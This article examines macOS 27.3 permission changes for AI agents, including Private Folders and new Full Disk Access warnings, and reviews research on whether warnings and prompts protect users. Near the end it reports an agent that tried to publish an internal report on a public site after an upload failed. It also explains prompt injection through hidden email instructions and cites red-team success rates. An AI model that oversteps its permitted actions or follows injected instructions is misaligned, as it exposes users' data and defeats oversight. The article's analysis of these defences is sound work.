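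People who build with agents objected for a different reason. The developer Peter Steinberger wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work "without constant babysitting", but Apple added new ones. He said he had a Mac with no data to protect, yet he still couldn't leave it unattended to build iPhone apps. The alerts are about exposing private data, so they do little for him. Apple could let owners declare that a Mac holds no private data and skip the alerts, but scammers would then tell their victims to do the same.

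### How a Private Folders request works

In beta 3, Apple responded to developers' objections about file access with Private Folders, which, according to Pandey, lets an app request access to specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. Levytam (2026) adds in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* that before the user grants permission, the prompt shows how many emails or messages the app could access.

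For the woman who wants to know when her sister's train arrives, a request would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's developer has decided that it needs her mail to answer such questions, so the agent requests the mail folder and nothing else.
2. macOS shows her a prompt with the number of emails the agent could read. If she has kept 40,000, to take an invented figure, she learns that the request covers all of them.
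3. If she agrees, the agent can search her mail. It gets no access to the Messages database, which would need a request of its own.
4. If she refuses, the agent has to do without her mail or ask her to find the email herself.

This reverses Apple's 2018 decision not to let apps ask users for access to their mail and messages. It resembles the separate Messages permission that Deep News suggested in August.

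The number makes the request more concrete than the name Full Disk Access does. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) presents it as a measure of how many emails a user could be exposing to AI services. The number measures only quantity, though, and a single email from a doctor may be more sensitive than thousands of shop receipts. It also shows how broad the permission still is, since the agent gets access to all 40,000 emails to find one about a train.

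### What beta 3 answers

| Objection to beta 2 | After beta 3 |
|---|---|
| An app can't say which folders it needs | Answered for private folders |
| An app can't find out which folders it has | Can't yet be judged |
| Users have to find the app and add it by hand | Avoided if the app needs only private folders |
| There are too many combinations to test | Partly answered |
| There is no read-only access | Can't yet be judged |
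| The developer can't give a reason in the dialog | Can't yet be judged |
| Permission records fail and are hard to reset | Can't yet be judged |
| An app can't ask for a narrower kind of control over other apps | Not answered |

Tsai's spam filter is among the apps with the most to gain, because it needs access only to mail. DropDMG may gain little, because someone who wants to copy the whole Library folder still needs an app that can read all of it. Maccy gains nothing, because its problem involves key presses, not files.

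Grant's objection is only partly answered, because an app that requests three folders may still get only two. But the developer now chooses which folders to request, and can keep the list short and test how the app handles the likely refusals. Under beta 2, the user could pick any set of folders.

The permission records need longer testing. Tsai's evidence comes from customers with years of accumulated settings, so a few days of testing by enthusiasts won't show whether Private Folders has the same faults.

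### What agent makers would have to change

macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 6 December, when Levytam described the new prompts. Private Folders will help users of an agent only if its maker builds in the narrower request, as Viticci had noted of the folder option in beta 2.

OpenAI's obvious candidate is its Messages plugin, which in August required Full Disk Access to read a single database. Meta could go further and match each of Muse's connectors to a permission in macOS. If a user declined to connect Messages, Muse would never request access to that folder, and macOS would block Muse from reading it even if a fault in Muse later switched the connector on. Jason Aten believed he had made that choice in September, but only Meta's software was enforcing it.

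Anthropic's texting plugin is a harder case because it runs in a terminal. macOS would probably give the permission to the terminal app, so every other command the user ran there could read her messages too. That would still be better than giving all those commands access to the whole disk.

In October, Moren pointed out that one request for everything is easier for a developer than several small ones. The new screens weaken that incentive because each new customer now has to go through three red warnings to grant full access. But many customers will stay on older versions of macOS, and supporting both systems takes work. C-Command's manual already has three sets of instructions for Full Disk Access, depending on the version.

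The incentive is even weaker for people who already use an agent, because macOS 27.3 keeps their existing permissions. Apple tells anyone who wants to limit such an app to remove its access, add it again and choose folders.

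## What is known about whether warnings and indicators protect users

Apple designed the new screens on the assumption that people make better decisions about a risk when they see it clearly. In the announcement of beta 2, which Tsai quotes, Apple wrote that the changes would help users understand the danger and "empower them to make informed decisions". Apple mentions no user testing in the passages he quotes from the announcement and the support page. By early December, the screens had been available to the public for less than three weeks, too short for much outside research. The available evidence comes from older phone and browser warnings and from 2026 studies of how people answer AI agents.

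### Whether people read permission requests

Just before installing an app, Android users once saw a list of everything it could access, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others choosing and installing apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% looked at the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know the list existed.

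Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. But 20% of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions, so the list did help a minority.

Felt and colleagues based their work on a model in which a warning works only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and cares enough to act, in that order. Most people either did not notice the Android list or did not understand it. Users should be more likely to notice Apple's screens, because they can't turn on Full Disk Access without clicking OK beside each statement. They may also find the statements easier to understand, since "messages" and "emails" are plainer words than the names of many Android permissions. Still, a person can click OK without reading the words next to it.

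### The safer default

Making Choose Folders the default button is the change by Apple that is best supported by evidence. Researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania tested a similar idea on the page Chrome displays when it cannot confirm that a connection to a website is secure. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that many more people made the safe choice when the visual design steered them towards it. Google put the new design into Chrome 37, and the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

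Yet few people in the study understood what the warning said about the threat or the data at risk, which the researchers called disappointing. Their warning had made people safer without making them much better informed. That is encouraging for Apple's choice of button but counts against its premise.

Warnings may help users less on a Mac than in Chrome. Someone who turns back from a suspicious website often loses only a page she can find elsewhere, but a Mac user who gives an agent access to too few folders gets an agent that fails at its task.

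### Extra clicks

Turning on Full Disk Access used to take one click and now takes about eight. The best data on whether extra clicks put people off comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which recorded what people did when Chrome or Firefox displayed a security warning. It covers about 25.4 million warnings, all from users who had agreed to share data with the browser makers. The table shows how often people continued to the website.

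| Warning | Browser | Clicks needed to continue | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | Firefox | 1 | 7.2% |
| Site may install malware | Chrome | 2 | 23.2% |
| Site may steal passwords | Firefox | 1 | 9.1% |
| Site may steal passwords | Chrome | 2 | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be secure | Firefox | 3 | 33.0% |
| Connection may not be secure | Chrome | 1 | 70.2% |

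Only the results for connection warnings fit the idea that extra clicks deter people. For the other two kinds of warning, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox, yet a larger share of its users continued. Among Firefox users who had made the first two clicks past a connection warning, 84% also made the third, which suggests that most people decide early and then click through the remaining steps. Akhawe and Felt concluded that the number of clicks probably did not cause the gap between the browsers.

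Apple requires more than three clicks and a password, which might stop some people who would complete a shorter sequence, but there is little evidence for this. A user who has just installed Muse and wants it to search her mail has probably decided to grant access before the red buttons appear.

The table also shows that people heed some warnings, since more than three quarters of them turned back from suspected malware. One likely reason is that the malware warnings were almost always right. Connection warnings often appeared because a harmless site was badly configured, and people overrode them far more often. Apple's warning is closer to the connection warnings, because most apps that need Full Disk Access are ordinary utilities. That supports Heer's worry that showing the warning for harmless apps will weaken it.

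Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. In Chrome's most experimental version, which mainly attracts advanced users, 54.8% continued past the malware warning. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may be more willing to take risks, but they could not tell how many of these users had good reason to continue.

### Repeated prompts and the macOS 15 precedent

People respond less to a warning they have seen before, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and kept falling after that. A warning that changed its appearance held people's attention better. Apple's dialog looks much the same for every app, so someone who has just set up half a dozen utilities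 on a new Mac may barely look at it when it appears for an AI agent.

Apple had trouble with repeated prompts in 2024, when it made people reconfirm that an app could record the screen:

1. In test versions of macOS 15 (Sequoia) that summer, the prompt returned every week for each app, and again when the user first opened the app after a restart. It affected video calls in Zoom and Slack as well as screenshot tools, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps* (2024).
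2. By 7 August, 9to5Mac was reporting an "uproar from Mac users" and no comment from Apple. A developer had found an entitlement that might exempt an app, but Apple had not explained how to get it.
3. Before the finished version came out, Apple changed the interval from a week to a month, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency*.
4. In macOS 15.1, due that October, Apple reduced the prompts again for apps that a person used regularly and had already approved. Users still could not turn them off for good.

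The complaints show that the prompts annoyed people, but not whether the prompts also led anyone to catch an app that was recording them without good reason. Apple explained the last change by saying that these users had "already acknowledged and accepted the risks". Research on habituation supports asking them less often, because they would soon have stopped reading the prompts. But an app used every day also has the most opportunities to record something private.

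A user who turns on the optional recurring prompts in macOS 27.3 for a busy agent could see far more prompts than macOS 15 ever displayed.

### How people answer AI agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the largest set of figures on whether warnings protect users. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

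Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

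The testers would probably be more careful with their own files than they were in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain by the setting alone.

Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that people think about some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans appear less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. Apple's Full Disk Access dialog also appears rarely, so users may give it more thought than they give to a command after approving many others. Anthropic's experiment is more relevant to the option of making an app ask every time.

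Programmers give a more favorable account of their own behavior. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read agents' requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true figure is higher. One interviewee said that an agent is supposed to save time, and that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point".

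Some users stop permission requests altogether by switching on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and attributes 80 of them partly to users who had done this and 31 to requests that did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script may show only a short, familiar command, although the script could do almost anything.

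Most Mac users are not programmers, and the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) resemble them more closely. Yan had 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The permission requests described each action in plain language, including the data or the amount of money involved.

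One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the agent's actions. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, but 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages that it did not need, and 12 let it read recent bank transactions, even though they could see what it was requesting. The agent's stated purpose may have persuaded some of them, since checking someone's bank activity sounds helpful for planning a trip budget.

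Another group of 35 people set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, including access to private information. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent later asked 23 of them whether it could read private messages, 17 agreed. The share of excessive activity this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved every action, but its members felt just as much in control.

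The simulation put nobody's real messages at risk. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the group with rules. But the result suggests a risk with Apple's optional prompts. A user may choose to be asked because it feels safer than deciding in advance, then agree nearly every time. If she instead denies an agent access to Messages in the settings, she doesn't have to refuse each request.

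Salerno and colleagues' survey also found support for narrower permissions. Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, which Tsai has asked Apple to add, and 81.3% were more willing when the request had clear limits. But 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Apple's choice of folders gives these people an option between full access and none.

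### Counting the messages at risk

Private Folders shows the user how many emails or messages an app could read. Research on phones suggests that showing people specific numbers can change what they do. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) followed 23 Android users for 22 days. The researchers spent a week recording what the users' apps did, then gave the users a tool for changing permissions. A week later, the researchers added a daily message showing each person how many times their apps had used their location, contacts, calendar or call log.

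The messages made a difference even to people who had already had the tool for a week. Of the participants, 95% looked at their permissions again, and 58% restricted some of them further. The effect is large, but the study was small, its last phase lasted only eight days, and it had no control group that kept the tool without receiving the messages.

Apple's count of how much an app could read is a promising idea, but the evidence for it is indirect. Almuhimedi and colleagues told people what their apps had already done, which was often a surprise. Apple shows the count before the app has done anything. A user may already know that she has 40,000 emails, and the count will always be large for an agent that needs to search old mail.

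A message with similar numbers, shown some time after the user grants access, would be closer to what the researchers tested. If macOS showed her that an agent had opened 900 of her emails in a week when she had asked it about one train, she could judge whether that was reasonable.

### Lasting indicators and incomplete settings

Beta 2 relies on quieter reminders, such as the red stop sign in the settings and the symbols in the menu bar. The evidence that this kind of indicator protects users is weak. Akhawe and Felt review several laboratory studies of the padlock and similar symbols in browsers. In one, eye tracking showed that none of 16 people looked at the padlock while browsing normally. In another, researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails that linked to fraudulent websites. Of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 90% fell for the fraud, compared with 45% of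 those who saw a warning that interrupted them in the same browser. Nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for it.

Early testers noticed and complained about Apple's menu bar indicator, but they were enthusiasts looking for changes in a new version. If a harmless utility keeps the indicator on all day, most people will probably stop noticing it, as they did with the browser padlock. It could still help someone who suspects that an agent is active and wants to check.

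The settings can mislead a person who checks them. Howard Oakley's April tests for The Eclectic Light Company showed that they can list an app's access to a folder as off while the app still has it by intent. In the passage Tsai quotes, Oakley adds that the app may not appear in the list at all. He also found no informative entries about such access in the system's logs. Unless Apple has since changed this, new symbols beside the list of permissions will not help, because the list leaves out this access.

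### What a clear warning cannot prevent

Even a user who reads a warning carefully and chooses sensibly is deciding only whether an app can reach her data. She can't see what the app will do with it. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A warning about access would not have helped, because the agent had legitimate access to the report and was trying to finish the job.

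Most agents also send what they read to a company's servers, where macOS has no control over it. Some of the programmers Salerno and colleagues interviewed were unsure how the agents they used every day handled data. One wondered where his code went and whether a company might train models on it. Another was more comfortable when his employer ran the model on its own machines. Users cannot learn how their data will be handled from the Mac's dialog, because that depends on the agent maker's systems and policies.

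A stranger can also misdirect a trustworthy agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the model in an email or on a web page. For example, an agent searching a woman's mail for her sister's train details might open an email with hidden instructions to forward her bank statements, and the model may follow them as part of its task. Because the agent already has permission to read her mail, macOS would not block it, and she would have granted that permission however clear the warning was.

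How often such attacks succeed varies widely. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 of them, ten times each, on programming agents in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's automated check turned on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's own check on, and 19.03% with full access and no check. OpenAI has since updated its check, and a test of its model funded by a competitor is not conclusive. The results suggest that protection inside the agent matters a lot, but a user looking at Apple's dialog cannot tell how good that protection is.

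When an attacker gives an agent instructions, narrow permissions help even though warnings don't. An agent that can read only the mail folder cannot hand over the Messages database.

Apple's prompt shows the user how many emails an agent could read, but the people who sent those emails never see the prompt and still have no say. Critics of OpenAI's Messages plugin raised the same complaint about that plugin in August.
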